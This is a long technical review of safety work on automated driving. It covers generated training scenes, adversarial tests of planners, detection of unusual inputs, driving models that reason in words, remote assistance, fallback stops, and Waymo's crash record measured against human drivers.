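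The team applied the method to 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded traffic. It chose scenes in which two driving policies disagreed and only one proposed a good path. The average NAVSIM score was 0.637 using Vista's videos to select paths and 0.783 using the neutral model's. Always picking the better path would have given 0.959. Since the good paths all scored above 0.9 and the bad ones below 0.2, selection must have found the better path about eight times in ten with the neutral model and six with Vista, compared with five by chance.

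### The staged pedestrian tests

The team also made its own recordings on a controlled route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, in February and March 2026. A human driver took a research van past a parked vehicle at roughly 7 to 14 kilometres per hour while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the van's path. The six trials differed in the dummy's clothing, whether there was snow and whether the dummy emerged from behind the parked vehicle.

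The team took ten frames from each trial, five before the dummy started to cross and five after. For each frame, the world model compared braking with driving on, and the driver's choice counted as correct.

| World model | Correct before the crossing (drive on) | Correct during the crossing (brake) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Neutral world model | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The neutral model made three errors, each time choosing to brake slightly early, in the last frame before the dummy moved. In one crossing frame, it assigned a reward of 0.06 to driving on and 0.98 to braking. Vista assigned 0.75 to driving on and 0.59 to braking, because in its video the dummy stayed about the same distance away while the van advanced.

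This is good evidence that the bias affects decisions and that the repaired model works with a camera it was not trained on. It is much weaker evidence about a car's safety. The model scored stored frames after the event and never controlled the van, and it takes about 23 seconds to generate a four-second video. The sixty frames come from six slow drives, so they amount to far fewer than sixty independent tests. A much simpler system would probably have passed too, because the dummy was already moving into the van's path in the crossing frames, and ordinary emergency braking responds to that. The study compares its model only with Vista.

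### Generated trucks for a detector

Unusual footage can help train perception software as well as improve prediction. Success is easier to measure in perception because an object is either detected or missed. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving world model from the Chinese company Meituan and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team tested it on trucks that haul large trees. From behind, the branches hide almost the whole truck, and the team had fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings.

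Cheng and colleagues adapted the world model by training a small set of extra parameters and keeping the original ones fixed. Half of the adaptation data showed tree-hauling trucks and half showed ordinary driving. They then used the adapted model to generate 500 ten-second clips of these trucks in different scenes. They trained one detector on 50,000 real clips and another on the same clips plus the 500 generated ones.

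On a test set with 99 labelled positions of such trucks, the first detector found 1.0% of them and the second found 69.7%. Ordinary detection did not suffer, as mean average precision on the regular test set was 66.7% for the first detector and 66.8% for the second.

The gain is strikingly large, but the 99 positions could come from very few trucks. At ten frames per second, a single truck followed for ten seconds would supply about 100 positions. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the test trucks also appeared in the few clips used to adapt the generator. If they did, the detector may have learned to recognise particular trucks. The experiment also compares only two training sets, so it does not show whether repeating the few real clips many times would have worked as well.

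A car may still drive into a truck that its detector has found. Cheng and colleagues leave closed-loop tests of driving policies to future work.

### World Engine: practising on reconstructed failures

*World Engine* (June 2026), a paper from the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and other institutions, does measure driving. The team starts with a policy that has learned to copy human drivers, checks its planned paths against recorded traffic, and keeps the scenes in which the car would hit something or leave the road. It rebuilds these scenes by Gaussian splatting and uses a diffusion model to vary how the other vehicles behave, so one recorded conflict can yield hundreds of versions. *World Modeling for Physical AI*, a blog post by kashyap7x, places this approach closer to classical simulation than to open-ended generation.

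The policy then practises in the simulated scenes by reinforcement learning. The training maximises the average of

R − λ Σₜ KL(π(·|oₜ) ‖ π₀(·|oₜ))

Here R is the total reward for safety, comfort and progress over a run, oₜ is the camera images at time t, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the original policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' choices differ, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Without the penalty, a policy trained only on emergencies could lose its ability to drive normally. The team mixes recorded ordinary driving into the training data for the same reason.

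The original policy failed in 5,340 training scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset of recorded drives. The team tested the retrained policy in closed loop on 288 other difficult scenes, each four seconds long. A run counts as a success if the car neither collides nor leaves the road. Progress measures how well the car keeps moving along its route. The score for ordinary driving comes from an open-loop test.

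| Further training on | Success in difficult scenes | Progress in difficult scenes | Ordinary driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original policy) | 73.7% | 46.7 | 85.6 |
| Recorded ordinary scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 87.7 |
| Recorded difficult scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 88.5 |
| Synthetic replays of difficult scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 82.6 |
| Closed-loop practice in difficult scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 | 88.5 |
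| Closed-loop practice with generated traffic (full method) | 88.9% | 47.7 | 89.0 |

The full method cut failures from about 76 scenes to 32. The comparisons suggest that practising in a world that reacts matters more than extra recordings, which barely changed the success rate. They also show that the success rate can be misleading on its own, because a car that hardly moves will rarely hit anything in four seconds. Training on synthetic replays raised the success rate almost as much as the full method, but the car made much less progress and its ordinary driving got worse. Even in the full method, the generated traffic increased success but reduced progress from 56.7 to 47.7.

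The team found that the retrained policy beat one trained on twice as many recorded scenes. It estimates that its method matches the effect of about 14 times as much recorded training data, but that figure comes from extending a curve well beyond its last measured point.

Huawei then applied the method to its driver-assistance system, starting from a policy trained on about 80,000 hours of driving. In the company's own simulator, collisions with vehicles that cut in fell by 45.5% across 643 difficult cases. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8%, and those at intersections by 24.1%. In 10,986 ordinary simulated cases, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% and those with stationary objects by 20.0%.

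On the project's web page, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the 45.5% as the system's overall reduction in collisions and mention more than 10,000 scenarios. But that figure is the largest of the results and applies only to the 643 cut-in cases. The number of collisions also cannot be worked out from the percentages, because a fall from 11 to 6 and a fall from 110 to 60 are both 45.5% reductions.

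The team also drove each version for about 200 kilometres on public roads in Shanghai. The safety driver had to intervene once with the original version, when it failed to slow for a car merging into its lane, and never with the retrained one. The paper concludes that the gains carry over from simulation to real driving, but one intervention cannot support that conclusion. If the two versions were equally good, a single intervention would be equally likely with either. By the rule of three, 200 kilometres without an intervention rules out only rates above about one every 67 kilometres.

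### Attacking a copy of the planner

World Engine searches existing recordings for failures, so it cannot find a kind of failure that no recording contains. In October 2026, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz published *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, which creates new conflicts that target the weaknesses of one planner.

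They first asked why planners crash in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that places the tested car in reconstructions of real streets with another vehicle in its way or on a collision course. DiffusionDrive, a published end-to-end planner, had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, so it crashed mainly because it planned badly. A vehicle counted as detected if the planner found it in at least half of the chances between 5 and 35 metres away, so some of these collisions could still involve late detection. Even so, the result justifies leaving the perception software unchanged and retraining the rest.

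Searching for attacks directly would be too expensive. The search has to calculate how a small change in the attacking vehicle's motion affects the planner's response, and the planner needs video. Generating one scene for six cameras takes about 1.4 hours of computing on a graphics processor, and an attack needs about sixty attempts. Seyam and colleagues avoid the video in four steps:

1. They copy the part of the network that plans and attach a small adapter, with less than 1% of the planner's parameters. The adapter translates the true positions of lanes and vehicles into the internal signals that the perception software would have produced. This copy is the surrogate.
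2. A program adjusts the acceleration and steering of one attacking vehicle until it comes as close as possible to the path the surrogate plans. It repeats the search for different angles and timings of approach, so that it does not keep finding the same attack.
3. With the attack fixed, another program looks for an escape that stays on the road and keeps at least 4 metres from the attacker after a one-second reaction delay. It finds none for 15% of attacks, and the team discards those.
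4. A video model called MagicDriveV2 renders 50 of the remaining scenes. The real planner trains on them, with the escape as the correct answer, together with ordinary nuScenes driving.

The search takes about 30 hours of computing for each planner, and the rendering takes another 70. Running the real planner on video for every attempt would take roughly 4,300 hours.

After this training, collision rates on NeuroNCAP fell from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for another planner, SparseDrive. Seyam and colleagues report that performance on ordinary nuScenes scenes stayed largely the same. Training DiffusionDrive on the scenes made for SparseDrive reduced its collision rate by only 6.7 points, compared with 18.3 points for the scenes made for it.

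This last result supports the paper's claim that the attacks exploit faults of a particular planner. It also means that a library of dangerous scenes built for one software version may help the next one less, which is slightly discouraging for a developer who releases new software every few weeks. The 50 scenes are easy enough to generate again, but the study does not show what happens after several rounds. In the nuPlan experiments, repeated rounds of World Engine training tended to make the small policy unstable.

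### Failures that standard benchmarks miss

Both planners had done well on standard benchmarks but crashed in more than a quarter of NeuroNCAP's scenarios. The standard nuScenes test is open-loop and consists of ordinary drives, so a planner can score well by continuing smoothly along the road.

NeuroNCAP's breakdown for DiffusionDrive is more informative than the total. The car crashed in about 7% of runs with a stationary vehicle, 57% of those with an oncoming vehicle and 50% of those with a vehicle approaching from the side. The overall rate is 29.0% if every run counts equally, or 37.5% if every category does, which is how the benchmark calculates it. Neither figure estimates the crash rate on real roads, because the benchmark's designers chose how often a vehicle comes straight at the car.

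Challenger, another benchmark, keeps the open-loop format but adds generated video of vehicles that cut in, change lanes suddenly or enter a blind spot. Seyam and colleagues cite its finding that planners collided up to 26 times as often as in the standard nuScenes evaluation. The ratio alone does not show how serious the problem is, because a rise from 0.1% to 2.6% and one from 1% to 26% would both be 26-fold.

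Challenger is designed to bring each attacking vehicle close to the recorded path without touching it, and it discards scenes in which that path would be unsafe. A planner that collides has therefore left a safe path. But the recorded driver did not react to the attacker, which was absent from the original drive, and the attacker does not react to the planner. A sensible evasive manoeuvre can therefore count as a deviation from the recorded path, which is treated as correct.

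The World Engine experiments show the difference between open-loop and closed-loop scores more directly because they tested the same policies both ways. Further training on recorded ordinary scenes raised the policy's open-loop scores in both ordinary and difficult scenes but lowered its closed-loop success rate. Training on recorded difficult scenes raised the open-loop score in those scenes from 47.1 to 59.2 but left closed-loop success unchanged.

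Benchmarks for world models have a similar gap. By the usual statistical measures, the neutral world model's video of ordinary driving was about as realistic as Vista's, or more so. Those measures did not reveal that one model would generate an imminent crash 86% of the time and the other 9%. Anyone who chooses a world model for safety work needs to test it on recorded crashes, which few developers seem to do.

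### How far to trust a generated test

A generated test can expose a real weakness in a driving system, but errors in the generated video can also cause a false failure or hide a real one. The van that vanished in Vista's video, for example, would turn a failed test into a pass. M4World's evaluation gives some idea of how common such errors are. Cheng and colleagues used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether each requested object appeared in the generated video. This checker found the right kind of object in 90.6% of cases, compared with 95.4% in real video, so it also makes mistakes. The check covered only objects more than 100 pixels across on their shorter side, so it left out distant pedestrians, whom a fast car most needs to detect early.

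Objects can also appear in the wrong place. When the Wisconsin team specified a new path for a pedestrian, the generated pedestrian moved sideways about 84% as far as instructed, compared with 96% for vehicles. If a test calls for a pedestrian to step two metres into the road and the video shows 1.7, a collision may become a near miss. Engineers can check for this by measuring the generated video, but they have to measure every scene.

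Errors build up in long closed-loop runs, as they did in OmniDreams, and World Engine's images degrade far from the recorded path, as NuRec's did. The nuPlan tests last only four seconds, which limits these problems but leaves out many mistakes that develop slowly, such as stopping in a live lane after a successful swerve. M4World can generate a minute of stable video, helped by training on its own long outputs, but Cheng and colleagues assessed its stability without a driving policy in control.

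The experiments also cover a narrow range of dangers. Seyam and colleagues use one attacking vehicle per scene. World Engine's traffic model is weakest on pedestrians and cyclists, according to its team. The neutral world model has only a forward camera, so it cannot show a vehicle about to hit the car from the side. None of these tests includes a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic.

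Circularity is harder to spot in the results. On nuPlan, World Engine trains and tests in the same simulator, and its reward has much the same components as its test score. The policy could improve by learning the simulator's quirks, such as how its simulated drivers yield. The Wisconsin team modelled its reward on the NAVSIM score, then used that score to evaluate the choices. M4World used a vision-language model both to write the descriptions of objects and to check the results against them, so a mistake that such a model makes consistently would go unnoticed.

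The planner-attack study is a better test, because its planners trained on scenes generated by MagicDriveV2 and were tested in NeuroNCAP on reconstructions made with different software. The planners therefore can't have improved merely by getting used to one renderer. An improvement on Challenger would be less convincing, because Challenger also uses MagicDriveV2. The NeuroNCAP scenes still resemble the training scenes, since both sets derive from nuScenes and use vehicles on a collision course.

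### What would show that a gain carries over

A developer could test whether generated training transfers to real vehicles by comparing two fixed versions of the software, one with that training and one without. Before any driving, the developer would use the simulator to predict how much better the version with the training will do and in which situations. Both versions would then drive a car through the same staged conflicts on a closed track, with real sensors and soft targets. Some of these conflicts should be ones that were not generated for training. If the predicted differences appeared, and several other pairs of versions gave similar agreement, the developer would have some reason to trust the simulator for conflicts of that kind.

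Track tests cannot show whether the new version causes problems in ordinary traffic. To test this, the developer would randomly assign the two versions to cars on the same routes, without telling the safety drivers which one they had. Counting interventions would provide some early evidence, but measuring the rate of serious injuries would take fleet-scale mileage.

No public study appears to have done this. The Wisconsin trials used real images but no automated driving, the planner attacks stayed in simulation, and the truck experiment measured detection. Wayve has reported close agreement between GAIA-3 and road tests, but without figures. World Engine's 200 kilometres in Shanghai come closest. A convincing version of that comparison would not be expensive. If the original software's true rate is one intervention every 200 kilometres and the new training halves it, each version would have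 to drive about 9,000 kilometres to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ten test cars, each covering 200 kilometres a day, could finish both in nine days.

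## How a car responds to an unfamiliar situation

Training on generated scenes prepares a car only for dangers that somebody has recorded or thought to generate. When the car meets any other danger, its neural networks still compute a path from the sensor data, often with no outward sign that anything is wrong. Other parts of the ADS therefore have to detect that training did not cover the scene and keep the car safe in it.

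Suppose a shop awning has collapsed in a storm and lies across half a city lane, its fabric flapping. A well-designed ADS could respond in stages:

1. Software compares the scene with the training data and finds it unusual.
2. The ADS judges the risk, mainly from how close the object is to the planned path and whether the car can stop in time.
3. The planner chooses a cautious action, such as slowing down, which also gives the sensors longer to look.
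4. If the planner still has no acceptable path, the car sends a request to remote staff.
5. If that fails too, the car stops in the safest place it can reach.

An awning that falls ten metres ahead leaves no time for most of this, so the car simply has to brake.

In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe similar choices for a car turning left across oncoming traffic with a blocked view. The car can turn, adjust its timing, creep forward to see more, wait, or abandon the turn. They argue that the software should consider any future that could change this decision, not just the most likely one. For example, a pedestrian probably won't step out from behind a parked van, but the possibility may be reason enough not to accelerate.

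### Detecting unusual inputs

A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether a scene is familiar. A classifier that can choose only between car, pedestrian, cyclist and sign has to divide 100% probability among those four labels, and it may give an awning a 97% probability of being a sign.

Developers can instead measure how far a scene lies from the training data. As a network processes an image, it computes a list of internal numbers, z, called features. The developer records the features of the training images and calculates their mean, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image is then

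D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

With one feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, D also accounts for how the features normally vary together. Suppose the two features are an object's distance and its apparent size, with a correlation of −0.9 because distant objects look smaller. An object that is 1.5 standard deviations farther away than average and 1.5 standard deviations smaller has a D of about 1.5. If it is instead 1.5 standard deviations larger at that distance, D is 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself. The developer sets a threshold for D, and the software raises an alarm when D exceeds it.

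Real features are rarely this easy to interpret, and the score can only be as good as the features. If the network has learned to treat dark, flat patches as shadows, it may encode the awning as a shadow and give it a low score. It may also give a high score to a harmless street in strange evening light.

Another method compares several copies of a network trained from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to diverge where training data were sparse, so the divergence measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, comes from variability in the world. In a familiar situation, all the copies may give even odds that the driver ahead will turn left or right, and the car should still be careful.

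Copies of a model trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Developers often calibrate a model by adjusting its probabilities until events it rates at 10% happen 10% of the time. But Ma and colleagues point out that calibration cannot add a hazard that is missing from the model.

### Why most alarms are false

Imagine a detector that raises an alarm in 99% of hazardous scenes and in 1% of ordinary ones. If one scene in 100,000 contains a hazard, a million scenes contain ten, and the detector catches 9.9 of them on average. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms in the remaining scenes, so an alarm is right only about once in 1,000. In general, if s is the detector's sensitivity, f its false-alarm rate and p the share of scenes with a hazard,

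P(hazard | alarm) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be correct.

Developers can require two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to one in 10,000 and about one alarm in 11 would be correct. But successive camera frames are nearly identical, so whatever caused a false alarm in one usually causes another in the next. Errors from a camera and a lidar are closer to independent because the two sensors have different weaknesses.

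Even the original detector is useful, because a hazard is about 100 times as likely after an alarm as before it. But its alarms are too often false to justify a drastic response. If the car assesses one scene a second, it gets a false alarm roughly every 100 seconds. Passengers would barely notice if the car eased off the accelerator each time, but they would not put up with an emergency stop.

### Avoiding objects without naming them

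A lidar pulse bounces off an awning even if no neural network can classify the object. Software can therefore divide the space around the car into small cells and mark each as free, occupied or unknown. A simple collision check moves the car's outline along the planned path and rejects the path if the outline would overlap an occupied cell.

The ADS also has to check that the car can stop in time. At speed v, with a delay t and braking a, the stopping distance is

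d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 36 metres to stop if it starts braking after half a second and slows at 4 metres per second squared. If the awning comes into view 45 metres ahead, the car stops about 9 metres short of it. At 20 metres per second, the car would need 60 metres, so it would have to brake harder or steer around the awning.

These checks use geometry instead of learned categories, so they don't get worse merely because an object is rare. A lidar would have registered the branches of M4World's tree-hauling trucks as something solid, even when the detector missed the trucks.

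Geometry alone does not distinguish a harmless obstacle from a dangerous one. Steam or a drifting plastic bag may cause needless braking, while standing water, wet concrete and an open manhole may not register as obstacles. A few widely spaced cones leave a physical gap that the car is not supposed to drive through. This may partly explain why Waymo has had to file recalls over flooded roads and work zones. Unknown moving objects are also harder to handle because the software cannot predict well what they will do, so the planner can only leave them more room.

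### Driving models that reason in words

Some developers hope that language models can supply the missing understanding, because general text and images cover far more situations than recorded driving does. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes one or more sentences about the scene, and then outputs a path. NVIDIA trained one of the best-known examples, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), on 700,000 video segments with labels that link what is visible to a driving decision, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. A separate network turns the images and the generated text into a six-second path.

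The NVIDIA team compared it with a version that had trained on the same driving but output only a path:

| Measure | Path only | With reasoning | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path error, difficult scenes | 0.99 m | 0.87 m | Open-loop |
| Runs that left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 | Simulator, 75 scenarios |
| Runs with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 | Simulator, 75 scenarios |
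| Distance per at-fault close encounter | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 | Simulator, 75 scenarios |
| Computing delay | 29 ms | 99 ms | One workstation processor |

The path error makes both versions look more accurate than they are, because it measures only whichever of six proposed paths turned out closest to the human driver's. A car has to pick one path without knowing which will be closest. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) notes that the released successor, Alpamayo 1.5, gives no score for ranking its proposed paths.

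The simulator results are much stronger evidence about staying on the road than about avoiding other people. The paper's abstract reports 25% fewer close encounters, but in 75 scenarios that is a drop from about three to about two, well within the stated margins. The test was also only partly closed-loop. The camera images changed with the car's path, but the other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car.

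The team drove the model in a test car on city streets and reports that nobody had to intervene. The paper gives no mileage and no comparison with the simpler version, so the drive does not confirm that the gains in simulation carried over to real roads, although the paper claims it does.

Generating the sentence takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds. A car at 15 metres per second travels about one metre in that time, a small delay that is worthwhile if the reasoning improves the decision. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that this step takes 78.5% of computing time. Another model, AdaThinkDrive, saves time by reasoning only when a scene seems to need it.

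### Whether the path follows the reasoning

A model that explains its driving well may not drive as it explains. When the NVIDIA team rewarded a small version of the model only for the quality of its reasoning, the average reasoning grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of paths that matched the reasoning fell from 62% to 53%. An extra reward for matching the two raised that share to 85%. Adding a safety reward cut the rate of close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7%.

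Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, collected scenes in which a model's text announced a move to the left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. The path matched the text in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about what chance would produce. For AutoVLA, a model from another group, it matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another.

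The measure may be unfair to the NVIDIA models. Their text often describes a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left may then return to its lane or follow a bend to the right. Manalu and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by rewriting the decision in a model's text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and letting the model compute a new path. This shifted Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a harmless rewording did. Blanking out the cameras shifted it by 3.28 metres. AutoVLA and a fourth model, ORION, reacted more when the team deleted the text or replaced it with dots than when the team changed most of its meaning.

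A weak response to false text is not necessarily dangerous, since a car should respond to a visible lorry even when the text wrongly states that none is there. But it means engineers cannot rely on the text to explain why the car acted. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object from the images, the new text no longer mentioned it, but the new path did not always match that text.

### Dedicated capacity for corner cases

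Developers can also reserve part of a network for rare scenes. In a mixture of experts, a small router weights the outputs of several subnetworks, so one can specialise in hard braking without changing what another has learned about steady traffic.

In *Addressing Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this design to forecasting the paths of other road users. They selected scenes from nuScenes in which vehicles were less than two seconds from a collision on their current course, and grouped the scenes into turns, crowded streets, hard braking and sudden acceleration. With four experts and a small language model, the system's average error was 1.38 metres in turns, compared with 1.40 for the best rival, and 1.05 metres in hard braking, compared with 1.10. In the results table, the system's errors are 1% to 8% below the best rival's across all four groups,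 although the improvements stated in the text are at least 5.7% on one measure and 15.1% on another.

Without the experts, the error in turns rose to 1.86 metres in one table and 1.73 metres in another. The experts evidently help, but by how much is uncertain. The system takes 64 milliseconds for a scene with 12 road users, less than the rival systems it was compared with. All these tests were open-loop forecasts, so they do not show whether a car using the system would drive more safely.

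Turns and hard braking are also familiar events. The router has to send the fallen awning to experts trained on something else. In a more relevant experiment, the system was trained only on ordinary scenes and still made better forecasts for the four difficult groups than two rival models did. Liao and colleagues attribute this result to the language model's general knowledge. However, the moving objects in that test were still ordinary road users, in more difficult traffic.

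### Help from remote staff

When Waymo's software cannot resolve a situation, the car can send a question to remote assistance staff. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* reports that staff can watch live video from the exterior cameras, choose a lane or propose a path. They do not steer or brake. Waymo said in a letter to Congress, described in Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), that the car can reject the staff's advice and that staff do not passively watch cars for signs of trouble. A US-based response team can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 3 kilometres per hour, but had done so only in training.

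Tesla goes further by letting remote staff drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. They can take over only when the car is moving at 3 kilometres per hour or less, according to Independent en Español's *Tesla reconoció que, en “raras ocasiones”, sus robotaxis pueden ser manejados*.

Waymo says that advice arrives within seconds on average, and that the car usually resolves the situation itself before then. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* reports that the connection to Waymo's staff in the Philippines adds a delay of 250 milliseconds. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 75 metres in five seconds. Remote staff can therefore help a car that has stopped or slowed down in front of the awning, but they cannot respond quickly enough to prevent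 an imminent collision with it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of them work in the United States and half in the Philippines, and that no other operator uses overseas staff.

In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked seven operators how often their staff step in, and none would say. A partial answer is now available from California's filings, in which Hubbard counted 4.9 assisted stops per thousand miles. If that rate applied to the four million miles that Waymo's fleet drove each week in February, each assistant on duty would have averaged fewer than two such stops an hour. That load is light, but it leaves out other duties and the moments when many cars need help at once.

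A report by Senator Markey's office (2026) found that the connection delay varied between companies, which set their own limits. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this. The claim is also doubtful because a car asks for advice when its own software cannot resolve a situation, which may be when the software is least able to recognise wrong advice.

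### The costs of stopping

The final fallback is what SAE International calls a minimal-risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 car has to reach one without human help. The safest place to stop depends on the road and on what is wrong. A car with working sensors can usually drive to a parking space or a wide shoulder. If a car can no longer detect what is beside it, stopping in its lane may be safer than crossing another one. After hitting a pedestrian, a car should normally stay where it is, because pulling over could drag the person.

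Stopping in a live lane is also dangerous, as when another driver rear-ended Autoware's car in a TeraSim test. Suppose a car stopped at every alarm from the detector that is right once in 1,000 times, and stopping prevented a crash in half of the real hazards. A thousand stops would then prevent an average of 0.5 crashes. If one stop in 2,000 led to a rear-end crash, those stops would also cause an average of 0.5, leaving the total number of crashes unchanged. The policy could still be worthwhile if the prevented crashes involved pedestrians and the new ones only damaged bumpers, as might happen on a slow street, but a rear-end crash on a freeway can be fatal.

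The needless stops also delay other people. Waymo's cars blocked junctions during a San Francisco blackout. Texas tightened its rules after robotaxis got in the way of first responders. They require licensing and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

Repeated waiting can be a problem even when each decision to wait is sensible. Ma and colleagues warn that it can end in deadlock or make other drivers behave less predictably. They propose that the ADS confirm it has a workable backup before starting a manoeuvre it cannot undo. For example, a car that waits at the line before a left turn delays the drivers behind it by a few seconds, but a car that stops halfway through the turn is left in the path of oncoming traffic.

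## Crash records and reconstructed crashes

Every part of an ADS, from its perception software to its fallback stops, affects how often its cars are in crashes that hurt people. Analysts can count those crashes directly once a fleet is large enough. They also need a benchmark for human drivers, which is harder to obtain because companies and human drivers report crashes under very different rules.

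### Matching two kinds of crash report

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated cars under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, any physical contact counted. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers only have to tell the police about crashes above a damage threshold, such as $1,000 in California and Texas, and many don't report even those. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of crashes with injuries to the police.

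Waymo deals with the mismatch by adjusting the figures for human drivers. It takes police records and mileage from the counties where its cars operate, leaves out freeways, and raises the count of injury crashes to allow for unreported ones. If police record 68% of injury crashes, the true number is the recorded number divided by 0.68, or about 47% higher. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

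Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), narrowed the driverless figures instead. They merged duplicate filings from July 2021 to December 2024 into 977 incidents and kept the 736 that were crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have called the police about such a crash in an ordinary car. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, including 64 that involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* calls this a common-sense standard, but it is also subjective, so at least two of the three researchers had to agree on every case.

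The benchmark also depends on where people drive. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice elsewhere, and 10% of human miles but 60% of robotaxi miles are downtown. The human average for the city is 2.4 crashes per million miles, but it would be 4.4 if people drove 60% of their miles downtown, as the robotaxis do. Waymo weights its benchmarks to match where its robotaxis drive.

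In San Francisco, the human benchmark depends heavily on the area it covers. The IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, based on the whole urban region, including Oakland. Waymo's weighted benchmark for San Francisco is 7.25, or about 4.9 before the correction for unreported crashes. Most of that gap presumably comes from the higher crash rate in the dense city. Even against the lower IIHS benchmark, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes, although the reduction was only 35% for police-reportable crashes of all kinds.

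Weighting by place doesn't account for other conditions, such as time of day. Waymo concedes that people crash more often late at night, but the mileage data it uses are annual averages with no breakdown by hour. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that reflects more night driving, the benchmark is too low, which is slightly unfair to Waymo.

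### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. These comparisons include every crash in which a Waymo was hit, regardless of who was at fault. From them, the company estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, though this estimate depends as much on the benchmark as on the cars' performance.

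Waymo's edition to March 2026, which covers 220.6 million miles, gives these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.91 | 0.71 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.68 | 0.30 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 1.11 | 0.06 | −95% |
| Death or serious injury | 0.23 | 0.01 | −94% |

The correction for unreported crashes affects only the injury row. Without it, the benchmark falls to about 2.66 and the reduction to 73%.

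Earlier studies found reductions of similar size. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), the first in a series by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. Their peer-reviewed follow-up in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction at intersections. Teoh and colleagues used their own method on about 50 million miles and estimated that the rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

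The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, summarises their results for 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, which were 88% and 92% below the rates for human drivers in the same areas. Because there were only two injury claims, against about 25 expected, the 95% interval for the reduction in injury claims is wide, from roughly 71% to 99%. Claims can also arrive long after a crash. But they measure liability, so they are less affected by crashes in which someone else ran into a stopped Waymo.

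### Crash types with smaller gains

The average reduction in injury crashes hides large differences between types. Waymo's counts to March 2026 were:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
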